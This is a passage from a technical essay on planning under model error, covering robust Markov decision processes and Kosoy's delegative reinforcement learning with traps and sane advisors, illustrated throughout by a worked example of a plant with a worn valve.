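A similar bound applies when the kernel stays the same but the agent's actions change. Suppose that the intended and actual policies give action distributions within η of each other, in total variation, in every state. The coupling argument works as before, except that a wrong action can already affect the first reward. The copies receive the same reward at step t with probability at least (1 − η)ᵗ⁺¹, so the values differ by at most

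η / (1 − γ + γη),

and therefore by at most η/(1 − γ). Lobel and Parr's theorem gives the same result, because it also allows an error in the rewards, and replacing actions with probability η changes expected rewards by at most η. For η = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.091, compared with 0.090 for a kernel error of the same size.

Such changes arise when someone tampers with what the agent observes. The agent then applies its policy to the wrong state and draws its action from the wrong distribution. Ying and colleagues prove a bound for this case with one term for the immediate rewards and another, proportional to the range of the value function, for the later consequences. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) averages the total-variation distance over the states that the policy visits instead of taking the largest one. This gives a better guarantee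 for an agent that is easy to mislead only in states it rarely visits.

### Long horizons

The main objection to all these results is that they become vacuous at long horizons. The planner's loss is at most twice the linear bound and at most twice the coupling bound. The first reaches 1, a total loss, when γε = (1 − γ)/2. The second reaches 1 when γε = 1 − γ, which is roughly when the agent can expect one error per horizon. For a given small error, the sharper coupling analysis therefore only about doubles the horizon over which a planner has a guarantee. With γ = 0.9999, the kernel error must be below about 0.0001 for the coupling bound to exclude a total loss, and about 0.000005 for it to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1. The infinite-horizon limit raises further difficulties, which depend on whether the error can make an impossible transition possible.

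The range of the nominal values, w₀, is often far below 1. Suppose a ruined plant can be rebuilt, returning to state D with probability 0.02 at each step, and consider only the policy of working, which never enters S. With γ = 0.9999, the nominal value of D is still 1 and that of C is now 0.995, because rebuilding takes 50 steps on average, which hardly matters over a horizon of 10,000. The range is therefore about 0.005, and the bound on the value error is about 0.050. The true loss is 0.047, compared with 0.909 without rebuilding. At still longer horizons, the range shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ, so the bound stays near 0.05.

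More generally, a process is weakly communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) uses the fact that the unnormalised optimal values in such a process have a range of at most 2H, where H is the range of the bias function. The bias function records how much more or less total reward each starting state brings compared with the long-run average. The normalised range is then at most 2(1 − γ)H, so the planner's loss is at most 4γεH. This bound no longer grows with the horizon, because H doesn't depend on the discount factor.

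Other work replaces the horizon in similar ways. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2023) keeps the range of its value estimates below 16 times the mixing time, the number of steps until a process's state distribution barely depends on where it started. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) studies kernels estimated from samples, for which the normalised value error of a fixed policy grows with the square root of the unnormalised range, apart from logarithmic factors.

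This reply works when the agent can recover from its mistakes. In the original plant, C is absorbing, so the range is 1 at every horizon. The possibility of an irreversible catastrophe keeps the range large, so the bounds remain weak in the cases where safety matters most.

Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, raises a different objection, about the planner's forecast. Ramani, who minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, proves by counterexample that, at any finite sample size and any sufficiently high confidence level, the optimal cost in the estimated model can fail to be an upper bound on the policy's true cost. In the plant, the planner likewise forecasts a value of 1 and may receive 0.091.

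A planner who knows ε can correct the forecast by subtracting the coupling bound from the nominal value. For working, this gives exactly 0.910 at γ = 0.99 and 0.091 at γ = 0.9999. For repairing at γ = 0.9999, it gives a negative number, although the policy is worth 0.891. The correction subtracts the same amount from every policy, so it never changes their ranking, and the planner still chooses to work. To make a better choice, the planner must calculate separately how much the error can lower each policy's value.

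## Planning against the worst kernel within a given distance

A robust Markov decision process allows for the damage that errors could do to each policy separately. The planner chooses an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains every kernel it regards as possible, and solves

max over policies π of min over kernels P in 𝒫 of v(π, P),

where v(π, P) is the normalised value of π under P from a given starting state. The inner minimum is the worst-case value of a policy, and the planner takes the policy for which it is highest.

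The main attraction is that the chosen policy earns at least the value the planner computed, provided the true kernel belongs to 𝒫. The nominal plan's forecast has no such guarantee. Grand-Clément notes that if a planner builds 𝒫 from data by a method that captures the true kernel with probability 95 per cent, the policy earns at least the computed value with at least that probability.

Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973, but most current work builds on two 2005 papers, by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Both papers assume that errors in different rows of the kernel are independent and show that dynamic programming, the step-by-step solution of a Bellman equation, still works under this assumption. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) lists applications in medical decisions, hospital management,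 production planning and energy systems.

### Why independent rows make the problem solvable

The max-min problem is a game in which the planner commits to a policy and then an imaginary opponent, called nature in the literature, picks the kernel in 𝒫 that is worst for that policy. How hard the game is to solve depends on how freely nature can combine errors in different rows.

A total-variation ball is (s, a)-rectangular, so nature can choose each row independently of the others. Once the policy is fixed, nature faces its own Markov decision process with the same states. Its actions in each state are the rows that 𝒫 permits there, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. In each state, nature can choose the row that is worst for the agent given the values of the next states. Because the rows can be chosen independently, these choices form a single kernel in 𝒫 that is the worst from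 every starting state.

If the planner now optimises its own actions as well, the result is the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = maxₐ [(1 − γ) r(s, a) + γ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) v(s′)],

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of permitted rows for state s and action a. The only change from the ordinary equation is the minimum. Repeated substitution still converges, and as fast as before. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, bound the number of rounds in the ordinary case by the horizon times the logarithm of the initial error divided by the target error. For a horizon of 10,000 and a thousandfold reduction in error, that is about 69,000 rounds. The robust version needs no more, although each round also includes the search for the worst row.

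As in an ordinary Markov decision process, some optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state. That policy is also optimal in the ordinary sense for one kernel in 𝒫, the worst-case kernel at the solution. Robust planning with independent rows is therefore ordinary planning in a pessimistic model. Solving the equation gives both the policy and this model, and whether the policy is sensible depends on whether the model is.

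### One choice per state, or one choice overall

Suppose an agent at a fork chooses between two roads. One leads to a good place that pays 1 and the other to a bad place that pays 0, and the agent returns to the fork from both places. Grand-Clément uses a similar example in which the first road leads to the good place with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p.

If nature could choose the row for each road separately, it would send both roads to the bad place, and every policy would be worth 0. But if nature must choose one p for the whole fork, the agent can toss a coin to pick a road. It then reaches the good place half the time whatever p is, while an agent that always takes the same road may never get there. Sets in which nature makes one joint choice per state are called s-rectangular. They are less pessimistic than (s, a)-rectangular sets because nature can't make every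 action in a state as bad as possible at the same time, but the best policy may have to randomise.

*Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula that shows how randomising can help. Suppose that the total error across each state's actions, measured in L1 distance, has a fixed limit, and that concentrating all of it on one action lowers that action's value by σ. The best policy spreads probability equally over the k best actions, which guarantees their average value minus σ/k, with k chosen to make this as large as possible. If two actions have values 1 and 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the better action alone guarantees 0.5, but an even mixture guarantees 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.7. If σ is below 0.1, always choosing the better action is best.

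Memory can also help. Suppose that p is either 0 or 1 and never changes. The agent can try a road once, see where it leads, and take the right road from then on. With γ = 0.99, this policy has a value of 0.493, compared with 0.249 for the best policy that ignores the past. The advantage disappears if p can also take any value in between, because p could then be ½, in which case the agent learns nothing useful from trying a road. In general, when an s-rectangular set is closed and convex, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

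The problem becomes much harder when nature makes a single choice that affects several states. The worst choice for one state may then be a good one for another, so the minimum can't be found one state at a time. Grand-Clément proves that even computing the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so an efficient general method would also solve a large class of problems for which no efficient method is known. The proof uses a walker on a network who earns a reward only at home. Nature sets the transition probabilities, but those into each node must sum to one, as must those out of it. To keep the walker away from home for as long as possible, nature needs a round trip that visits every node once. Computing the worst case would therefore show whether such a trip exists, which is a classic hard problem.

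Grand-Clément shows that, among closed convex sets of kernels, only the s-rectangular ones let the robust Bellman equation give the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor. Coupled sets can still be tractable in special cases, for example when the rewards have a suitable structure.

### The worst case in a total-variation ball

For a ball of radius ρ, one can find the minimum in the robust Bellman equation by hand. The minimizing kernel moves a total probability of ρ to the least valuable state in the whole process, even if the nominal kernel never leads there, taking it from the most valuable successors first.

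Suppose three states have values 10, 5 and 0, and the nominal probabilities of moving to them are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so the nominal expectation is 9. With ρ = 0.1, nature moves 0.1 of probability from the first state to the third. The probabilities become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the expectation falls to 8. A contamination set of the same size would give 8.1, because a mixture has to take probability from the first two states in proportion to their nominal probabilities.

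There is also a dual formula, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number η:

worst-case expectation = max over η of {E₀[min(v(s′), η)] − ρ(η − v_min)}.

Here E₀ is the expectation under the nominal row, v_min is the lowest value of any state, and η is at least v_min. Shazman and colleagues use an equivalent form.

This holds because capping all values at η never raises an expectation, so the expected capped value is a lower bound on the true expectation under any kernel. The capped values lie between v_min and η, so an error of size ρ lowers their expectation by at most ρ(η − v_min). Every η therefore gives a valid lower bound. The largest of these bounds is exact, and it occurs when η is the value of the successor at which nature stops removing probability.

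In the example, where ρ = 0.1, nature takes probability only from the state worth 10. With η = 10 the cap changes nothing, and the formula gives the worst-case expectation, 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. With η = 5 it gives 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4.5, which is a valid lower bound but too low. If ρ were 0.9, nature would take all of the 0.8 from the state worth 10 and 0.1 from the second state, leaving an expectation of 0.5. The right choice would then be η = 5, for which the formula gives 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5.

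The formula contains only an expectation under the nominal kernel, which a planner can estimate by sampling from its own model, without having to simulate the worst kernel.

When each row gives the most valuable state in the process a probability of at least ρ, nature can move probability ρ from that state to the least valuable one. The loss is then ρ times the full range of the values, and the robust Bellman equation is the ordinary one with a penalty subtracted. Kumar and colleagues derive penalties of this kind for several distances, with a separate radius for each state and action. If the radius is the same everywhere, so is the penalty, and the nominal policy therefore remains optimal.

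A uniform radius does change the policy in other cases. Suppose that the lowest value of any state is 0. A gamble leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise to one worth 5, so its nominal expectation is 9.75. A safer action leads to a state worth 9 for certain. With ρ = 0.1, nature removes any chance of the 100 and cuts the gamble's expectation to 4.5, while the safer action still yields 8.1. The uniform ball therefore leads the planner to avoid actions that rely on unlikely successes. It doesn't in general lead the planner towards states in which accidents are impossible, because it allows accidents in every state.

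### A safe state that may also fail

In the plant with the worn valve, for example, a ball of radius 0.001 around every row allows S to move to the catastrophic state C with the same probability as D, so repairing the valve makes the plant no safer in the worst case.

At γ = 0.9999, the worst-case value of working is 0.091. Repairing earns 0.9 per step instead of 1 and carries the same risk in both states, so its worst-case value is 0.082. Repairing is worth 0.9 times as much as working at every discount factor, so the robust planner never chooses it.

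The floor is correct, since working earns exactly that much under the true kernel. But repairing would have earned 0.891, and the planner rejected it because of accidents in S that never happen. Solving the robust problem therefore leads to the same policy and the same loss as ignoring model error.

If the radius is 0.001 in D and zero elsewhere, the result is the opposite. Working still has a worst-case value of 0.091. When the agent repairs, nature takes its 0.001 from the most valuable successor, which is S, so that each attempt leads to S with probability 0.099, to C with probability 0.001 and back to D with probability 0.9. The worst-case value of repairing is

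v(D) = [0.9(1 − γ) + γ × 0.099 × 0.9] / (1 − 0.9γ) ≈ 0.891,

and the planner repairs. The total size of the error in D is the same in both problems. The only difference is that the second planner knows that S is safe.

### Different radii and coupled errors

The simplest reply to this criticism is that the radius doesn't have to be the same everywhere. Rectangular sets allow a separate one for each row, and the robust Bellman equation is no harder to solve. The planner doesn't even need to be certain that S is safe. The worst-case values below assume a radius of 0.001 in D and γ = 0.9999.

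| Radius in S | Working | Repairing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.082 |
| 0.0005 | 0.091 | 0.149 |
| 0.0001 | 0.091 | 0.446 |
| 0.00001 | 0.091 | 0.810 |
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.891 |

Repairing has the higher worst-case value once the radius in S is below about 0.00089, only 11 per cent less than the radius in D. But a high worst-case value requires a much smaller radius. The worst-case value of S is 0.9/(1 + 9,999ρ), where ρ is the radius in S, so it falls from 0.9 to about 0.45 when ρ reaches about one divided by the horizon. The planner therefore needs a reason to believe that S fails far less often than once in 10,000 steps, and the robust method can't provide one.

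For problems such as grid worlds, where an agent can't jump several squares at once, Kumar and colleagues recommend another restriction, which is that transitions that are impossible under the nominal kernel should stay impossible throughout the set. In the plant, this would remove the catastrophe from the planner's calculations.

The other response is to make the errors in different states depend on each other. A rectangular set allows the worst error in every state at once, which may be far less likely than errors in a few states. Ho and colleagues cite several proposals for coupled sets. One such set in Grand-Clément's notes, called "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice", limits how many states can depart from the nominal kernel.

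Suppose that at most one of the plant's states has an error, of size up to 0.001, but the planner doesn't know which. If it always works, nature puts the error in D, and the worst-case value is 0.091. If it always repairs, nature puts the error in S, and the worst-case value is 0.083. So far the coupling has hardly helped. But nature now has to guess what the agent will do. Let the agent toss a biased coin once, at the start, and then repair until the plant is safe with probability 0.53 and work forever with probability 0.47. If the error is in D, this policy is worth

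0.53 × 0.891 + 0.47 × 0.091 ≈ 0.51.

If the error is in S, working is safe and worth 1, so the policy is worth 0.53 × 0.083 + 0.47 × 1, which is also about 0.51. This floor is more than five times as high as the one for the rectangular ball, although the error in each state can be just as large. When both states can have errors at once, the coin toss doesn't raise the floor.

This is an improvement, but it has two drawbacks. The policy must remember the result of the coin toss, so solving the robust Bellman equation can't produce it. The floor is also an average over the toss. Under the true kernel, in which only D has an error, 47 per cent of the time the agent still runs the plant until it is ruined. Planning with information about which state is safe gives a much better result than planning with only the information that some state is safe.

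### Recent algorithms

For rectangular sets, the remaining work is mostly about speed. Ho and colleagues study s-rectangular sets that cap, for each state, the total deviation of all the actions' rows from their nominal versions. Each step of the robust Bellman equation is then a max-min problem over randomised actions and kernels. They reduce it to a small number of projection problems, each finding the distribution closest to the nominal one that meets a given condition. The method covers weighted L1 distance, which includes total variation up to a factor of two, as well as Euclidean distance and measures such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In tests on synthetic and standard benchmark problems, it was several orders of magnitude faster than state-of-the-art commercial solvers. It often takes only a logarithmic factor longer than solving the ordinary process.

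Such methods compute a value for every state, which is impossible when there are too many states to list. Shazman and colleagues' Robust Sparse Sampling plans only for the agent's current state. For each action, it samples several next states from the estimated model, then repeats this from each sampled state down to a fixed depth. Ordinary sparse sampling averages the sampled states' values as it works back up the tree, whereas the robust version puts them into the dual formula for total variation and picks the best η. This optimisation takes little computation because the function is piecewise linear, with breakpoints at the sampled values.

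The formula also uses the lowest value of any state, which may never show up in samples. Shazman and colleagues therefore assume a fail-state, like C in the plant, that has reward 0 and is absorbing under every kernel in the set. The lowest value is then 0.

They prove that the resulting policy comes within any chosen ε of the best worst-case value, using a number of samples that doesn't depend on the number of states. But for two actions, γ = 0.9, a radius of 0.1 and an error of 0.3 on their unnormalised scale from 0 to 10, their formula requires a depth of 22 steps and about 1.6 billion samples per action at each node of the tree. The number of samples grows roughly in proportion to 1/ρ² as the radius ρ shrinks, so the guarantee requires the most samples when the model is nearly right. In practice one has to use far smaller trees, which the theorem doesn't cover. In experiments on two benchmark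 problems with misspecified dynamics, the robust planner earned higher returns than ordinary sparse sampling and had substantially fewer catastrophic failures.

The difficulty with the plant remains under both algorithms, because a faster or more scalable solver given the uniform ball computes the same decision to keep working in less time.

### Learning which set is right

A planner who doesn't know which uncertainty set is right may be able to learn it. An ordinary learning agent considers many possible kernels, and its guarantees usually assume that one of them is true. This is a strong assumption if the environment is more complicated than any model the agent can represent. A robust learner can instead consider many sets of environments. It only has to assume that one of the sets contains the true environment, and it doesn't have to predict details that the set doesn't specify.

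*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops this idea for an agent that makes decisions in rounds. Each hypothesis assigns to every decision a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. In each round, nature may pick any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to the agent's decision, and its pick may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent's regret is its shortfall from the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis, so the agent is measured against the robust solution.

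Appel and Kosoy prove upper and lower bounds on this regret. The bounds don't match, but they are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses allow the average regret per round to shrink as a power of the number of rounds. One of their applications is robust reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions. They don't analyze how much computation the learner would need.

In the plant, one hypothesis might be that only D has errors and another that both D and S do. The robust standard is 0.891 under the first and 0.091 under the second, so an agent could gain much by finding out which is true. An agent that could run many plants one after another would see whether plants in state S ever fail, but an agent with a single plant can't learn from accidents this way, because the first accident puts the plant in C for good.

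## Confining the error to dangerous states and consulting an advisor

Any agent that learns by trying actions may make a mistake it can never undo, like the agent with a single plant. Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning addresses this by letting the agent hand some choices to an advisor who already knows which actions to avoid. Most versions assume the advisor never makes a fatal mistake. One version allows such mistakes, along with accidents that nobody can prevent, but only in dangerous states.

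### Traps

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a "trap" if entering it makes the agent's total regret grow in proportion to the horizon. Regret is the value of the best policy minus the value the agent obtains. Entering a trap lowers the agent's normalised value by a fixed amount that doesn't shrink as the horizon grows. The ruined plant, state C, is a trap.

Suppose an agent starts in a state with reward 1 and has two actions, a and b. In one environment, a keeps the agent where it is and b leads to a trap with reward 0. In the other, a leads to the trap and b is harmless. The agent cannot tell the environments apart before it acts. If it starts with a with probability p, then at long horizons it loses on average a fraction of about 1 − p of the possible value in the first environment and about p in the second. So in at least one environment it loses about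 half the possible value or more, however well it learns afterwards.

Most regret bounds avoid the problem of traps by assumption. Some assume there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes, and either return the agent to its initial state after each one or compare it with the best it could still do given its earlier actions. Under that comparison, an agent in a trap has no further regret, because no policy could do better from there. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such bounds eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. This is acceptable in a simulator, but not for an agent that steers a spacecraft or performs surgery and can't train reliably in simulation.

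### Handing choices to an advisor

At each step in delegative reinforcement learning, the agent either picks an action itself or delegates the choice to an advisor. An action has the same effect whoever picks it. After delegating, the agent sees both the advisor's choice and the next state.

Kosoy first proposed this in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where only the advisor observes the reward. If an action springs a trap in some environments but is necessary for high value in others, and no earlier observation distinguishes them, no learner can guarantee a good result in all of them. The essay therefore needs an advisor who already knows something about the environment. It also requires the advisor to be more likely to choose the best action than any other action, which is a strong requirement.

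Kosoy (2017) replaced this condition with a much weaker one in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*. Let V⁰(s) be the limit of the best normalised value from state s as γ approaches 1, and let Q⁰(s, a) be the same limit for an agent that takes action a first and behaves optimally afterwards. An action is zeroth-order optimal if Q⁰(s, a) = V⁰(s). A detour of 1,000 steps lowers the normalised value by at most 1,000(1 − γ), which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. An action that only wastes time is therefore zeroth-order optimal, but one that leads to an avoidable trap is not.

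In the 2019 version, an advisor is ε-sane if it meets two conditions in every state:

- It takes only zeroth-order optimal actions.
- With probability greater than ε, it takes some particular action that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

The advisor can be right only one time in a hundred, as long as it never makes an irreparable mistake. It can even choose at random among slot machines, because no choice there has lasting effects. Always delegating therefore gives the agent no useful guarantee, so the agent must learn to do better than its advisor.

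### The 2019 algorithm and its regret bound

The agent starts with a list of N equally likely hypotheses. Each consists of a transition kernel and a policy for the advisor that is ε-sane under that kernel. One of the hypotheses is true. The algorithm combines a known learning method, posterior sampling, with a rule for delegating:

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts a policy that is optimal for it.
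2. Before each action, the agent checks all the hypotheses it still considers. If the advisor would never take that action under one of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts itself.
3. After each step, the agent updates its beliefs, treating any choice by the advisor as evidence. It then discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it was following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates when none does.

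The check works because a sane advisor never takes a fatal action. If the advisor sometimes takes an action under every remaining hypothesis, and the true hypothesis is among them, the action can't be fatal in the true environment. The threshold creates a risk, with probability at most η(N − 1), that the agent discards the true hypothesis. But without the threshold, the agent might have to delegate again and again because of a single very improbable hypothesis.

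In the example with actions a and b, the agent needs to delegate only once. Suppose the agent draws the hypothesis under which a is harmless. Under the other hypothesis the advisor would never take a, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes a, which rules out the other hypothesis, and the agent can act alone from then on.

Delegation is generally informative because the agent delegates only when its remaining hypotheses differ on what the advisor might do. Kosoy proves that each delegation yields information of at least order ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N / (ηε).

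The average regret over the hypotheses is at most a constant times

ηN + t/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + (1 − γ)T ln N (1/ε + A) / η²,

where A is the number of actions and t measures, roughly in steps, how much a recoverable error can cost. The term ηN covers the risk of discarding the truth. The term t/T arises because each interval may leave the agent in a worse position, though one from which it can recover. The square root bounds the loss from following wrong hypotheses, and the last term bounds the loss from delegating. Longer intervals reduce t/T, and a lower threshold reduces ηN, but both changes raise the last two terms. With η proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T proportional to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four shrink like (1 − γ)^(1/4).

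The regret therefore tends to zero as the horizon grows, even though the environment has traps and the agent cannot start over. But halving the bound takes a horizon 16 times as long. The bound for any single hypothesis also grows slightly faster than N^(3/2). With two hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1, t = 10 and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound is about 0.87 at a horizon of 10,000 steps and falls to 0.1 only at about 59 million. The bound on the number of delegations rises tenfold when the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long.

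Kosoy notes that the analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. The agent must also know the discount factor in advance, because η and T depend on it.

### When every delay is dangerous

In the plant with the worn valve, an advisor that works in D even once in a million steps isn't ε-sane. Under the true kernel, an agent that always repairs in D reaches the safe state S with probability 0.990, so V⁰(D) is about 0.8911. Working for one step first adds a 0.001 risk of ruining the plant and lowers the value to 0.8902. The difference is small, but it doesn't vanish at long horizons, because the ruin is permanent. Repairing is therefore the only zeroth-order optimal action in D.

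An advisor who meets the condition already repairs the valve as fast as anyone can, so the agent can't make the plant any safer than the advisor would.

Like *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the October 2017 essay allowed for corrupt states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable. It required that the advisor's actions never lead to one. If C counts as corrupt, even an advisor who always repairs fails this requirement, since every repair attempt may end in C. Kosoy concedes that the condition is unrealistic for human advisors and unsuitable for studying how AI could mitigate catastrophes, because it assumes that the advisor can already avoid them.

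The framework with dangerous states followed in November 2017. The 2019 paper came later but uses the simpler setting, without dangerous or corrupt states.

### The catastrophe process and local sanity

A catastrophe process is a Markov decision process whose states are divided into safe, dangerous and corrupt. As before, a mitigation policy has no chance of leaving the safe states or of moving from a dangerous state to a corrupt one. A proper mitigation policy also reaches a safe state with probability one.

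Let pₙ be the probability that a proper mitigation policy has reached a safe state after n steps. Its mitigation time is

m = Σ (n + 1)(pₙ₊₁ − pₙ),

where the sum runs over all n from 0. The policy never leaves safety again, so pₙ₊₁ − pₙ is the probability that it first arrives at step n + 1, and m is the average arrival time. Read literally, the definition requires the same average from every dangerous state. The proofs need only an upper limit, so one can take m to be the longest of these averages.

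Next, Kosoy changes the reward to ½ + ½r in a safe state with original reward r, and to 0 in all other states. Every safe state therefore has a higher modified reward than any dangerous or corrupt state, whatever their original rewards.

The definition of sanity also compares an action with a reference policy π* rather than with the best possible behaviour. An action is zeroth-order optimal relative to π* if, in the limit as γ approaches 1, taking it once and then following π* is worth at least as much as following π* from the start.

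Let P be the actual kernel and π the advisor's actual policy. The advisor is locally (ε, δ)-sane at discount factor γ if there are a benign kernel B, a benign advisor policy β and a deterministic reference policy π* that fit together. P and π must differ from B and β only by δ-perturbations, the small mixtures in dangerous states defined earlier. The policy π* must be a proper mitigation policy under B. Four further conditions must hold:

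1. Under the actual kernel P, π* is optimal from every state at discount factor γ.
2. Under the benign kernel B, β is a mitigation policy.
3. In every safe or dangerous state, β takes only actions that are zeroth-order optimal relative to π*, under B and with the modified reward.
4. In every safe or dangerous state, β takes the action of π* with probability greater than ε.

Condition 1 concerns the environment. Getting to safety must be the best plan in the real process, even when accidents are taken into account. Condition 2 means that the advisor never risks corruption or abandons safety, except for occasional errors in dangerous states. Condition 3 allows the advisor to waste time but not to settle for a permanently worse outcome, such as closing the plant for good when it could have been repaired. Condition 4 ensures that the agent can learn the right action by watching the advisor, though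 it may have to watch for a long time.

Condition 3 judges actions relative to π*, which repairs, so one step of work only delays reaching safety, and both working and repairing satisfy the condition. If the standard were instead the best behaviour under the benign kernel B with the original rewards, the condition would forbid repairing. Without accidents, working in D forever is worth 1 and the repaired plant only 0.9, so repairing would be a permanent loss.

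The modified reward would also have solved this problem, since it makes it worthless to work in D forever. But once the other conditions hold, the modified reward doesn't affect which advisors qualify. An action that satisfies condition 2, followed by π*, reaches safety with certainty under B, so in the limit only rewards in safe states count, and the formula ½ + ½r keeps their order.

### Which advisors of the plant are locally sane

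Let γ = 0.9999 and δ = 0.001, and let q be the probability that the advisor repairs in D. The benign kernel must remove every transition from D to C after a repair, because otherwise no proper mitigation policy exists. This δ is just large enough to allow that, and repairs then follow the nominal kernel. We can choose the nominal kernel for working too. The reference policy repairs in D, is optimal under the true kernel and has a mitigation time of 10 steps. Both actions satisfy conditions 2 and 3.

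Only condition 4 restricts the advisor in D. The benign policy must repair with probability greater than ε, and the actual policy may deviate from it with probability δ. An advisor is therefore locally sane whenever q is greater than (1 − δ)ε, which is 0.00999 for ε = 0.01. The next table compares this with the 2019 condition, treating C as an ordinary trap.

| Probability q of repairing in D | Probability of catastrophe if the advisor acts alone | 0.01-sane | Locally (0.01, 0.001)-sane |
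|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | yes | yes |
| 0.999 | 0.0099 | no | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | no | yes |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | no | yes |
| 0.005 | 0.667 | no | no |

The new condition is far more permissive. An advisor who repairs only one time in a hundred still qualifies, even though such an advisor ruins the plant half the time. An agent that learned from this advisor to repair, and then always repaired, would cut the risk of ruin to about 1 per cent, plus whatever risk it ran while learning.

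No advisor meets the definition if δ is below the accident rate of 0.001, because no permitted benign kernel then makes repairs free of accidents. No advisor qualifies at a horizon of 100 steps either, because working is still the best policy under the true kernel, so condition 1 fails. An advisor who shares the planner's mistaken belief in the nominal kernel would always work, and so fails condition 4 for every ε.

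### Objections to the advisor assumption

The last case shows how much delegation depends on the advisor knowing the environment. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* partly relaxes this requirement by considering advisors who only have beliefs about the environment. If the agent expects these beliefs to be well calibrated, it comes to perform about as well as anyone could with the same beliefs. This is a reasonable standard, but the agent is still limited by what the advisor doesn't know, so delegation doesn't help if neither of them suspects the valve.

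A reader of the same essay raised a doubt about advisors who err with small probability everywhere. The essay's main example, a "soft maximiser", usually chooses good actions but gives every action some probability, so it may step into a trap. Kosoy's reply grants this. Another reader's summary of the proof indicates why the total loss can still be small. Over a horizon of n steps, the agent delegates at most about n^(2/3) times. If each delegation loses 1/b on average, the total loss is at most about n^(2/3)/b, which vanishes if b grows faster than n^(2/3). Over a million steps, the average loss per delegation must be well below 1/10,000 for the total to be small. An advisor with a fixed error rate doesn't meet this requirement at long horizons.

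The 2019 algorithm is more fragile because it delegates only if, under some hypothesis, the advisor would never take the action. If every hypothesis gave the advisor a one-in-a-million chance of taking each action, every action would pass this check and the agent would explore without consulting the advisor. The proof therefore relies on probabilities that are exactly zero. Local sanity avoids this problem in dangerous states, because the agent's hypotheses there can describe the benign policy β, which leaves out the advisor's rare errors. A separate argument bounds the harm from those errors.

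Safe states have no such allowance, since β and π must agree there. Suppose the repaired plant had a switch that put the worn valve back into service, returning the plant from S to D. An advisor who pressed it once in a million steps would not be locally sane, even though the expected harm would be tiny. Over a horizon of 10,000 steps, the advisor would have only about a 1 per cent chance of pressing it, and if the next repair carried the usual risk, the chance of ruin would be about one in ten thousand.

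Kosoy argues that the requirement is reasonably realistic. In Kosoy's view, the agent only needs to be able to bring about a state of the world that the advisor would endorse, that preserves most of the value, and in which there is no impending catastrophe that the agent could prevent but the advisor couldn't. The agent might even build successors and then cease to exist, after which its remaining choices have no effect and every policy is trivially optimal. The requirement is plausible for a single hazard with a lasting remedy, such as the valve, but much less plausible if new hazards keep appearing, because then there may be no state that counts as safe.

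Commenting on the October 2017 essay, Michael Cohen objected to a step in one proof where Kosoy assumes that every state is reachable from the initial one and discards any that isn't. Cohen said this might leave only a single state, and that the result seems to apply only to ergodic processes, in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. The objection seems mistaken, because a trap can be reachable from the start even though the agent can't leave it. In the plant, both S and C are reachable from D, so the assumption discards nothing, yet the process isn't ergodic. Discarding unreachable states has no effect on regret.

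Cohen also questioned the essay's remark that standard regret bounds apply only to episodic problems. This objection was reasonable, and the 2019 paper is more careful, describing most known bounds as either episodic or limited to environments without traps.

The weaknesses of the advisor assumption have to be weighed against the dangers of learning without help. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021), Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter consider agents guaranteed to approach optimal performance in every environment of a very broad, computable class. They prove that, under an assumption about the true environment, any such agent will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability one. Roughly, the agent must keep testing new behaviour because something it hasn't tried might be better. If some tests are fatal, it eventually carries one out,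 unless it has already lost the ability to.

This doesn't contradict Kosoy's bounds, which apply to a limited list of hypotheses and an agent that gets outside help. Cohen, Catt and Hutter also propose an agent with outside help, which explores by deferring to a mentor and is guaranteed to approach the mentor's performance. Kosoy's aim is more ambitious, since Kosoy's agent is supposed to prevent catastrophes that its advisor probably wouldn't prevent alone.

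## What the advisor guarantee proves

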